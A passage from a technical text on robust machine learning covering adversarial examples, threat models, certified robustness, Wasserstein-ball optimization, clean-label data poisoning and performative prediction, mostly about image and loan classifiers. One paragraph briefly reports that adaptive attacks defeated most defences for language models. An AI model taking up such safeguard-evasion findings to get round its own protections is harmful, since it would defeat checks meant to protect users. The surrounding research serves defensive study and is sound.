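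Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, apply this idea by letting a classifier return a probability for each class. They show that saddle points calculated from a sample converge to those of the true distribution as the sample grows, but their analysis allows every measurable classifier, a far larger family than any network can represent. García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, instead randomise over a network's parameters and prove that, under smoothness conditions, an idealised version of their training algorithm approaches an approximate equilibrium.

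Randomising can backfire if the adversary learns the outcome of each draw. A spammer who knew which filter would check each message would get about 54% of messages through the provider's random mixture, more than if the provider always used the image filter. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret because the defender can easily replace it and the adversary cannot extract it by querying the system. If the defender makes a random choice once and then keeps it, the adversary may be able to extract it through queries.

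An adversary who has to move first is much like ordinary shift. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any procedure that does not depend on the defender's model defines another distribution, and the defender can collect samples from it and retrain. Email providers can do this with last week's spam, although spammers will then respond to the new filter. DRO makes the more cautious assumption that the learner commits to a model $h$ before the worst distribution $Q$ is chosen, as in $\min_h\sup_Q R_Q(h)$.

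### Threat models and perturbation sets

A threat model specifies what an adversary knows, what it may change, and by how much. It usually also specifies the adversary's goal, which may be to cause any error or a particular one. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an adversary with no limits could rewrite the model itself.

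Researchers distinguish white-box adversaries, who know the model and all its parameters, from black-box adversaries, who can at most submit inputs and observe some of the output. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows everything about the defence except small secrets, such as its random draws. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defence that works against white-box adversaries also works against black-box ones, but the reverse isn't true.

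What the adversary may change, and by how much, defines a perturbation set around each input:

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. For images, $d$ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\ell_\infty$. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, represents each picture by 3,072 numbers (a red, green and blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels). With the common budget of 8/255, the adversary can change every one of these numbers by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

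Such small changes became a research subject in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a leading image classifier change its answer by altering pictures in ways that people typically could not see. Inputs that an adversary designs to cause a mistake are called adversarial examples.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the adversary has made the worst permitted change to each input:

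$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(X)}\ell(h(x'),Y)\Big].$$

The label $Y$ stays the same because we assume that changes within the budget don't alter what the picture shows. With the zero-one loss, the expression being minimized is the probability that the model misclassifies at least one point in a random case's perturbation set. This is a form of DRO in which the adversary can move every case by up to $\varepsilon$.

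The inner maximum has an exact formula for a linear model. Suppose the model predicts a label $y$, either 1 or −1, from the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, and let $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ be its margin. Changing each entry of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and some permitted change lowers it by exactly that much. The worst-case logistic loss is therefore

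$$\ln\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)}\big).$$

If an image has 3,072 entries and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, an adversary with a budget of 8/255 per entry can lower the margin by 0.96. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.017, because their effects mostly cancel out. Networks may behave almost linearly close to each input, which is one proposed explanation of why networks that cope well with random noise can fail against an adversary.

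Neural networks have no such formula, so training relies on a search. For each training case, the algorithm changes the input in a few steps that raise the loss, staying inside the perturbation set, and then updates the model as if the result were an ordinary training case. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this min-max formulation standard in a 2018 paper. The search can miss the worst input, and training then underestimates the loss it is meant to minimise.

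A classifier with a low ordinary error rate can still have a high adversarial one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a conventionally trained network that classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but 0% once an adversary could change them within the usual limit on perturbation size. Hu and colleagues proved that reweighting single cases ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. Their theorem therefore does not extend to perturbation sets.

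The objective still averages over the training distribution $P$, so the adversary can alter each case but cannot choose which cases to start from. Adversarial training therefore offers no particular protection if the lender's third group doubles its share or if its members begin to repay differently.

### Robust image classification in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image classifiers from the public leaderboard RobustBench with conventionally trained models. The leaderboard measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four automated attacks. The table shows the most robust model in each category, the best conventional model, and the average accuracy that robust models lost on unmodified pictures compared with conventional models of exactly the same architecture. ($\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small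 pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.)

| Data set and budget | Most robust model, unmodified pictures | Most robust model, under attack | Best conventional model, unmodified pictures | Average loss, same architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
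| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

For CIFAR-100, Bunzel also reports a larger average loss of 17.5 points, which includes approximate matches between architectures. That figure is probably too high because, for at least the most robust model, the baseline appears to be 95.34%, the matched architecture's accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10.

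The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. Average accuracy on unmodified ImageNet pictures rose from 62.6% for the robust models of 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024.

Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on how often an adversary is present. If conventional models get every attacked picture wrong, the figures in the table imply that the most robust CIFAR-10 model (under the $\ell_\infty$ budget) makes fewer errors overall than the best conventional one when more than about 7% of pictures come from an adversary. For ImageNet the threshold is about 16%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison from 2018, in which the threshold for one defence was 7.1%. All errors have equal weight in these thresholds, but a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

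Training against a larger budget doesn't necessarily help. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 test in which using a stronger adversary late in training cut accuracy on unmodified pictures from 82.09% to 77.57%. Robust accuracy rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why robustness is hard to achieve. They generated pictures that a conventional CIFAR-10 network assigned to a given class with over 90% confidence, and found that these varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Natural pictures of a class, by the same measure, varied in about ten. A set with so many dimensions fills almost the whole space, so nearly every picture is close to one that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but even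 the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than those of natural pictures. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

Robustness to small changes does not make a model classify pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures for which two robust ImageNet models favoured different categories, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each of the four models used to generate the pictures matched people's choices about half the time. The design guarantees an average of one half, because exactly one model of each pair matches a person's choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models, which matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another's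 81.3% of the time.

### Do real adversaries make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues object that this research protects against an adversary who may not exist. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be imperceptible, and found no compelling example. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate visible changes to the picture. A spammer composes a message from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of what people notice, since moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

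They add that a defence can make a system less secure if it raises the error rate on unmodified inputs, because an adversary who can choose any input then has more ordinary mistakes to exploit.

The usual reply is that small changes are a minimal test. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited, but think that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The argument is simple if the real adversary can make all the small changes, because the maximum loss over a larger set of changes cannot be lower. It is weaker if the adversary cannot directly control the numbers the model receives, as may be the case for someone trying to get malware past a detector.

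Passing the test proves much less than failing it. In 2018, Madry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits was the strongest known defence under the small-change rules. The model's accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues allowed larger changes that left the digits readable. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers in this dispute, took a middle position in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He called the small-change problem a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but is not a model of real security.

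The toy game also remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. This is a good reason to doubt broader claims of robustness, but solving the game might not stop a spammer.

### Empirical and certified robustness

The robust accuracies in the table are empirical, meaning that they count the cases in which a particular set of attacks failed. A better attack might succeed on some of those cases, so the true robust accuracy can only be equal or lower. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the model's prediction. A proof method may fail to certify some cases that are in fact safe, so

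$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{empirical robust accuracy},$$

where certified accuracy counts only cases that the model also classifies correctly.

For the linear model, any correct prediction with a margin above $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ is certified. A neural network's predictions can be certified in a similar way if its designer limits how fast its scores can change. If the gap between the highest score and the next can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a gap of $g$ certifies the prediction against every change smaller than $g/L$. With $L=2$ and a gap of 0.5, this covers changes of Euclidean length below 0.25. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents an image classifier of this general type, though its results were not yet competitive with the best certified models.

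Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, works with networks that have no such limit. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network assigns a noisy copy to one class with probability $p>1/2$, no change to the input of Euclidean length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the certified distance is 0.32. The algorithm estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

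These distances are small. The tests in *LipShiFT* used a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about twelve times as far. A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside its perturbation set, and the share of future inputs that will receive a certificate is predictable only if those inputs resemble the test data.

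Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence that they work is only as good as the attempts to break them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that a total of 18 published defences were less robust than their designers had reported. One warning sign is a defence that scores better against a stronger adversary. The stronger adversary can do everything the weaker one can, so the test must have missed its worst case.

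Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on testing against adaptive adversaries, who know how the defence works and design their attacks to defeat it. Such tests take time and are hard to standardise. RobustBench tests all its models with AutoAttack, but also accepts results from adaptive tests and aims to show the best known robust accuracy for each model.

The same problem affects language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied 12 defences that had done well on fixed tests and found that most failed against adversaries who adapted to them. Certification is not yet a realistic alternative for these models because it needs precise definitions of the perturbation set and of failure. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers usually have neither for a general-purpose language model, since any text could be an attack and people disagree about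 which answers are harmful.

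## Transport balls: moving the training data

A borrower who moves a little money between accounts before applying for a loan creates a file that probably matches none of the bank's old ones. A KL or chi-square ball around the old files contains only reweightings of those files, so it excludes any distribution that includes the new file, however small the edit. A transport ball instead limits how far the old files move, so it can include inputs nobody has seen, as long as they are close to familiar ones or rare.

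### The cost of moving a distribution

Suppose half of the applicants in the old data owe 20% of their income and the other half owe 40%. Next year the first half will owe 25%, and nothing else will change. The KL divergence between the two years is infinite because the old data contain nobody at 25%, even though half of the applicants moved by only five percentage points.

Kuhn and colleagues picture a distribution as a pile of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand to take from each place and where to put it. If moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$ costs $c(z',z)$, the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns $P$ into $Q$:

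$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\big[c(Z',Z)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing cases $Z$ from $P$ with cases $Z'$ from $Q$. If the cost is the distance moved, the two years are $0.5\times0.05=0.025$ apart. Another pairing would send the 20% files to 40% and the 40% files to 25%. It produces the same distribution, but its cost is 0.175, and the distance is the lowest cost over all pairings. A transport ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $W_c(Q,P)\le r$.

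The $p$-Wasserstein distance is the $p$-th root of the minimum total cost when the cost of a move is the $p$-th power of its distance. Long moves count for more as $p$ grows. The limit is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which depends only on the longest move, however few cases make it. In the example, this distance is 0.05. If every move costs 1 whatever its length, the minimum total cost is the total variation distance, which is 0.5 in the example.

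A transport ball also builds in an assumption about the labels of unseen inputs. Under covariate shift without overlap, nobody knows how applicants with unfamiliar files will repay. In a transport ball, each unfamiliar file is an old one that has been moved, and if labels can't change, it keeps the old file's label. The ball is therefore useful only if nearby files have similar outcomes.

### The dual problem

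Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks harder than it did for divergence balls, because there are now infinitely many places to which each case could move. Duality again reduces the problem to a search over one number, plus a separate search for each case:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\lambda\,c(z',Z)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

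The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of movement. An adversary moves each case to wherever the loss minus the penalty for moving there is greatest, and the inner supremum is that greatest value. It is never below the case's ordinary loss, because leaving the case in place incurs no penalty. The term $\lambda r$ is the same penalty applied to the total movement allowed, $r$.

The right-hand side is an upper bound. If $Q$ is in the ball and a plan produces it at an average transport cost of at most $r$, then the expected loss under $Q$ is the plan's average of $\ell(Z')-\lambda c(Z',Z)$ plus $\lambda$ times its average cost. The first term is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most $\lambda r$. It is harder to prove that the two sides are equal when the right-hand side is minimized over $\lambda$. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally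 Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state this equality for any positive radius and any measurable loss that is bounded below, provided that $c(z,z)=0$ for every $z$.

### Adversarial training is a transport ball

Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss when an adversary can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$. This is exactly DRO over an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in which labels stay fixed because any move that changes $Y$ has infinite transport cost.

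The proof starts with any distribution $Q$ in the ball. Some plan produces $Q$ from $P$ without moving any input by more than $\varepsilon$ or changing any label. Each case therefore stays in the perturbation set around its starting point, so its loss is at most the highest loss in that set. Averaging over all cases shows that the risk under $Q$ is at most the adversarial risk.

For the other direction, move every case to the worst point in its perturbation set. This produces a distribution in the ball whose ordinary risk equals the adversarial risk, so the upper limit is reached. (If a perturbation set has no worst point, points arbitrarily close to the worst give the same supremum.) Hence

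$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}R_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(X)}\ell(h(x'),Y)\Big].$$

Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, describe the step from single cases to distributions as exchanging an integral and a supremum. The exchange works because the limit on movement applies to each case separately, so moving one case doesn't reduce how far another can move. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, cite six papers from 2017 to 2024 for the equivalence between the single-case and distributional forms.

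### A limit on each move or on the average

With an ordinary Wasserstein distance, the adversary has one limit on movement across all cases, so it can move some less and others further. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (3, 4) and a case has a margin of 2. A move of Euclidean length $t$ can lower the margin by at most $5t$, since $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so the case is $2/5=0.4$ away from an error. Moving the input by 0.3 in the worst direction leaves a margin of 0.5 and a correct prediction, while moving it by 0.5 leaves a margin of −0.5 and a wrong one.

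Now suppose there are ten cases. The classifier already gets one wrong, and the others have margins of 0.5, 1 and, for the remaining seven, 2. Their distances from an error are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The table gives the worst-case error rate when a limit applies to every move and when the same limit applies only to the average move. (A margin of zero counts as an error.)

| Limit | On every move | On the average move |
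| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

With an average limit of 0.03, the adversary can use a total of 0.3 on the ten cases. It uses 0.1 on the case with the smallest margin, 0.2 on the next, and nothing on the rest. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, point out that this is a fractional knapsack problem, which the adversary solves by starting with the errors that require the least movement. The problem is fractional because a plan can move part of a case's probability, which explains the 97.5% in the table. The dual gives the same answers. At a limit of 0.03, any multiplier from 2.5 to 5 makes its right-hand side 0.30.

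When the radius is too small to move one whole training case into error, the worst-case error rate is the current error rate plus the radius divided by the shortest distance a correctly classified case must move to be misclassified. In the example, a radius of 0.005 gives $0.1+0.005/0.1=15\%$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright conclude that, if the radius is small enough, a learner picks the classifier that maximizes that shortest distance among those with the fewest training errors.

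At larger radii, a classifier that makes more errors on the original data can have the lower worst-case error rate. Suppose Classifier A gets 10% of cases wrong and all its other cases are 0.1 away from an error, while Classifier B gets 12% wrong and its other cases are 0.4 away. At a radius of 0.02, A's worst-case error rate is 30% and B's is 17%. Hu and colleagues proved that reweighting single cases could never give B the lower worst-case rate, because reweighting ignores how close a correct prediction is to being wrong.

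### From transport to regularisation

For many linear models, DRO over a 1-Wasserstein ball is equivalent to ERM with a penalty on large weights. With the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, the loss never rises by more than the margin falls. If the labels are fixed, moving a point a distance $t$ lowers its margin by at most $\lVert w\rVert t$, so an average move of at most $r$ can raise the average loss by at most $r\lVert w\rVert$.

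The dual shows that this limit is exact. If the price $\lambda$ is at least $\lVert w\rVert$, no move pays for itself, and the inner supremum is just the ordinary loss. If the price is any lower, moving a case further and further away gives an unlimited profit, because the loss eventually rises by almost $\lVert w\rVert$ for each unit of movement. The best price is therefore $\lVert w\rVert$, and the worst-case risk is

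$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ln(1+e^{-m})\big]+r\,\lVert w\rVert.$$

If every case has a margin of 2, the weights are (3, 4) and the radius is 0.1, the worst-case average loss is $0.127+0.5=0.627$. An adversary who moves every case by 0.1 raises the average loss only to 0.20. Moving 1% of cases by 10 raises it to 0.61, and moving 0.1% by 100 raises it to 0.625. The worst case thus comes from changing a tiny share of applicants' files so much that a lender would hardly find them plausible. The penalty may still help in the usual way, by discouraging overfitting.

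When the distance each data point can move is limited, the norm appears inside the loss rather than in a separate penalty, as in the formula for adversarial training of a linear model. The norm then has little effect on examples with large margins, whereas the 1-Wasserstein penalty does not depend on the margins.

Kuhn and colleagues report a similar result for investment portfolios, whose loss is linear in the returns. As the radius grows without limit, the best portfolio spreads the money equally over all the assets. This happens because the penalty on the Euclidean norm of the weights eventually outweighs the evidence from past returns, and equal weights have the smallest norm of any weights that add up to one.

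The zero-one loss can't rise above 1, so moving data a long way adds too little loss to be worthwhile, and the penalty takes a different form. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that for linear classifiers the problem becomes minimising the average of a ramp loss plus $r\lVert w\rVert$. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for larger margins. A mislabelled record therefore has the same loss whether it is far on the wrong side of the boundary or just across it. In their tests on data with mislabelled points, this method was more robust than the hinge loss, a common alternative with no upper limit.

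### Fixing the price instead of the radius

Neural networks have no such formulas, and searching for the worst distribution within a given radius is intractable for them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the problem by fixing the price of movement in advance. With a price of $\gamma$ and squared distance as the cost, the learner solves

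$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(h(x'),Y)-\gamma\lVert x'-X\rVert^2\big\}\Big].$$

A large enough penalty weight makes the inner search for the worst move easy. For example, suppose that moving an input by $t$ raises the loss by $t+t^2$, and the penalty is the weight times $t^2$. With a weight of 3, the adversary's objective is $t+t^2-3t^2=t-2t^2$, which has a single peak at $t=0.25$ that gradient ascent will find. With a weight of 1, the objective is $t$, which has no maximum. In general, the penalty has to curve more sharply than the loss, which requires a smooth loss. Networks built from ReLUs, a common activation function with a kink at zero, are not smooth, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst move for them is NP-hard. They recommend smooth activation functions instead.

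Training works like other adversarial training, except that the search for a worse input takes steps that increase the adversary's profit (15 steps in the experiments) instead of staying inside a perturbation set. Training takes five to ten times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial methods.

The guarantee follows from the dual, which gives an upper bound at every price. For bounded losses, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every radius $\rho$ at once, the worst-case risk over the ball of radius $\rho$ around the training distribution is at most

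$$\gamma\rho+\text{(average of the inner supremum on the training data)}+\text{(estimation error)}.$$

The estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Apart from that error, the bound is exact when $\rho$ equals the average cost of the adversary's moves on the training data, so this radius results from the method rather than the user's choice. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the estimation error may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate. A user can also evaluate the dual on a labelled test set, which gives a bound with no estimation error, but only for those test cases. This bound holds whether $\rho$ limits the average cost or the cost of each move, because if no single move costs more than $\rho$, the average can't either.

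Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With the penalty they chose for moving the data, the inner search had a single peak for 98% of the training images. All the methods they compared were at least 99% accurate on unmodified digits. Theirs was the most robust against small attacks, including attacks measured by the largest change to any pixel, which it had not been trained to resist. Against large attacks, it did worse than the other methods. A lower penalty allows larger moves, but the inner search may then have many peaks, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

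### Poisoned inputs with correct labels

An adversary who poisons training data may replace a few records with anything. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) instead study an attack that changes every input slightly and leaves all the labels correct. Checking the labels won't reveal this attack, and discarding the affected records could mean discarding the whole data set.

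Adversarial training gives some protection here too. Let $P$ be the clean distribution and $\tilde P$ the poisoned one, and suppose the adversary moved no input by more than $\varepsilon$. Reversing each move turns $\tilde P$ back into $P$, so the clean distribution lies in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the poisoned one. The worst-case risk over that ball is the adversarial risk on the poisoned data, and therefore

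$$R_P(h)\le\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(X)}\ell(h(x'),Y)\Big].$$

A learner who makes the right-hand side small on poisoned data also makes the risk on clean data small. The defender usually has to guess the poisoner's budget. If the defender's budget is smaller than the poisoner's, the inequality can fail, and if it is much larger, the inequality holds but may be too loose to be useful.

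Tao and colleagues use a simple model to explain how adversarial training defends against poisoned data. One strong input averages 1 for cases with one label and −1 for the other, and many weak inputs average 0.01 and −0.01. All have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 40,000 weak inputs, the best classifier is right 98.7% of the time. A poisoner can reverse each weak input's relation to the label by shifting it by 0.02. The best classifier for the poisoned data relies on these reversed relations and is right about 9% of the time on clean data. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 uses only the strong input, because an adversary could reverse any of the weak ones. Its accuracy on clean data is 84%, well above 9% but below the 98.7% possible with clean training data. In experiments on image data sets, adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy lost to six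 practical attacks.

### What counts as a small change

Every result so far depends on the cost function, which the data don't determine. If distance is measured by the largest change to any one input instead of by Euclidean length, a budget of 0.3 lets the adversary change both inputs by 0.3. For the classifier with weights (3, 4), the margin of 2 then falls by $0.3\times(3+4)=2.1$, to −0.1, so the classifier gets the case wrong, although the same case is safe under the Euclidean cost with a budget of 0.3.

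Units also matter. Measuring income in kroner rather than thousands of kroner makes every income difference a thousand times larger, and so harder for the adversary to produce relative to a difference in years of employment. A sensible cost would reflect what borrowers can change. If the bank checks the input with weight 4 against an employer's records, moves in that input can be given an infinite cost. The adversary can then lower the margin by only 3 per unit, so the case is 0.67 away from an error instead of 0.4. Sinha and colleagues mention the same device for images, where it can confine the adversary to a small region.

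Holding the labels fixed is also a choice about the transport cost. It is reasonable if borrowers only make their files look better, for instance by passing money back and forth between accounts. But a borrower who pays off a large debt does become less likely to default. If a training case keeps the label "default" while its debts fall, the learner is penalised for giving debt its proper weight. Sinha and colleagues altered a handwritten 8 until each model misread it. Their own model read it as a 3, and they judged that its mistakes on such digits looked reasonable to people. If the altered picture now looks like a 3, the fixed label of 8 is wrong.

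Fixing the labels also excludes some ordinary shifts, because every distribution in the ball then has the same share of each label as the training data. If an outbreak raises the share of sick patients from 1% to 10%, the new distribution lies outside the ball at any radius, even if the patients' symptoms are familiar.

Selvi and colleagues allow label changes by adding a finite constant $\kappa$ to the distance whenever the label flips. A flip raises the logistic loss by exactly the margin, as reversing a preference does in Jian and Yang's method. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the adversary therefore flips a label only when the margin exceeds $\lambda\kappa$. A small $\kappa$ thus discourages very confident predictions.

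### Reshaping the ball

A ball large enough to contain the deployment distribution usually also contains many implausible distributions, and guarding against them reduces the learner's accuracy. Much recent work changes the ball's shape to exclude some of these or include more realistic ones.

Birrell and Shen study sets in which the adversary can alter each case, as in adversarial training, and can also change the mix of cases. The distance from $P$ to $Q$ is the smallest possible sum of an f-divergence, for reweighting $P$, and a transport cost, for moving the reweighted distribution to $Q$. With the KL divergence, the worst-case risk has the same formula as for a KL ball, except that each case's loss is replaced by its inner supremum from the transport dual. They also cover soft limits, which don't penalize moves up to a certain distance and penalize them increasingly beyond it. Earlier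 experiments had found that soft limits and reweighting each improved robustness to attacks. Birrell and Shen prove that the best worst-case risk computed from a sample is close to the true one with high probability, even though the radius doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

Adversarially trained models also overfit badly. Suppose one applicant in a thousand has a file at distance 5 from every file in the training sample. An ∞-Wasserstein ball around the sample then needs a radius of at least 5 to contain the training distribution, although these applicants add only 0.005 to the average distance. Selvi and colleagues therefore combine adversarial training with a 1-Wasserstein ball. This ball can be too large, so they keep only the distributions that also lie in a second ball, centred on auxiliary data such as synthetic records or records from another region. This requires estimating how far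 the auxiliary source is from the true one. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard for logistic regression, but a convex approximation outperformed the competing methods on standard data sets.

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the inputs into regions and limit how far the data in each region can move. In the example with ten cases, a limit of 0.03 on the average movement allowed an error rate of 30%. Suppose the two cases closest to an error are in the north, and the north and south each get half of the total movement allowed. The adversary can then cause one of those two errors and a quarter of the other, and it has to use the south's half on a case that is farther from an error. The worst-case error rate falls to 26.25%. The dual has one multiplier per region instead of one overall. In simulations the method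 could lead to better decisions than an ordinary Wasserstein ball, but they leave guarantees for finite samples to later work.

The cost function can also be learned. Moving an input in the direction (4, −3) doesn't change the score of a classifier with weights (3, 4), since $3\times4-4\times3=0$, so a set can allow large moves in that direction without raising the classifier's worst-case loss. In *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) use this to look for the set with the lowest worst-case loss among those that contain the true distribution with a required probability. They estimate the probability by resampling the training data, so the set accounts for sampling error but not for later changes in the population. They tested the method on portfolio choice and linear regression.

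*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses a forecasting model's past errors to correct the ambiguity set. Suppose a model puts the median demand for a product at 100 and the 80th percentile at 120, but only half of the outcomes in held-out data fall below the predicted 80th percentile. The true median is then about 120, so the method moves 100 to 120 and corrects other values the same way. It applies this map to every distribution in the ball, which changes both the ball's centre and how distance from it is measured. In simulations and a study of power outages, decisions based on the corrected set were closer to the best possible ones than decisions based on ordinary Wasserstein balls, even when the competing method retrained its forecasting model. The gains were largest when the model was of the wrong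 type, so that retraining could not remove its errors. The theory covers outcomes that are a single number in a bounded range.

Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, replace explicit transport with a set of distributions that a diffusion model can generate. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The set includes the distribution generated by every version of the model whose training loss on the real data stays below a limit. This approximately limits the KL divergence with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, which can stay finite when $Q$ includes unseen cases. The adversary adjusts the diffusion model to produce data on which the predictor does badly, and the predictor then trains on those data.

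Wen and Yang tested this on renewable-energy prediction, using data sets that differed from the training data. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Method | Average over test sets | Worst test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Transport ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

The transport ball beat ordinary training but lost to the KL ball on average, even though the KL ball cannot include unseen inputs and the transport ball can. Wen and Yang give separate results for six test sets in their main comparison, and the transport ball beat the KL ball only on the one closest to the training data. They argue that the usual approximations make transport methods too cautious. The diffusion set did best on all six, but it covers only changes that the diffusion model can represent, and finding the worst of these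 is a non-convex problem. Their proof guarantees convergence only to a point where small adjustments no longer help, which may not be the best solution.

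## When the deployed model changes the data

The balls and credal sets described so far contain the same distributions whichever model the lender picks, but real borrowers may respond to the choice. If a bank's model rewards frequent account use, they will move money around, and if it ignores account use, they won't bother. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, represent this with a distribution map $\mathcal D$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that results from deploying it. The model's performative risk is its average loss on that distribution:

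$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],\qquad Z=(X,Y).$$

Changing $\theta$ now changes both the predictions and the cases. If the map gives the same distribution for every model, performative risk equals ordinary risk.

The map assumes that deploying a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which models came before it, and that nothing but the model changes the data. The framework therefore doesn't cover the effects of a recession that begins in the month of deployment.

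### Applicants who change their files

In strategic classification, people alter their inputs to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that students whose parents own many books do better at school. An admissions office that used this pattern would encourage parents to collect books they don't read. Such applicants differ from a hostile adversary because they want to be accepted rather than to cause an error, so a good student and a good college can both gain from a correct decision.

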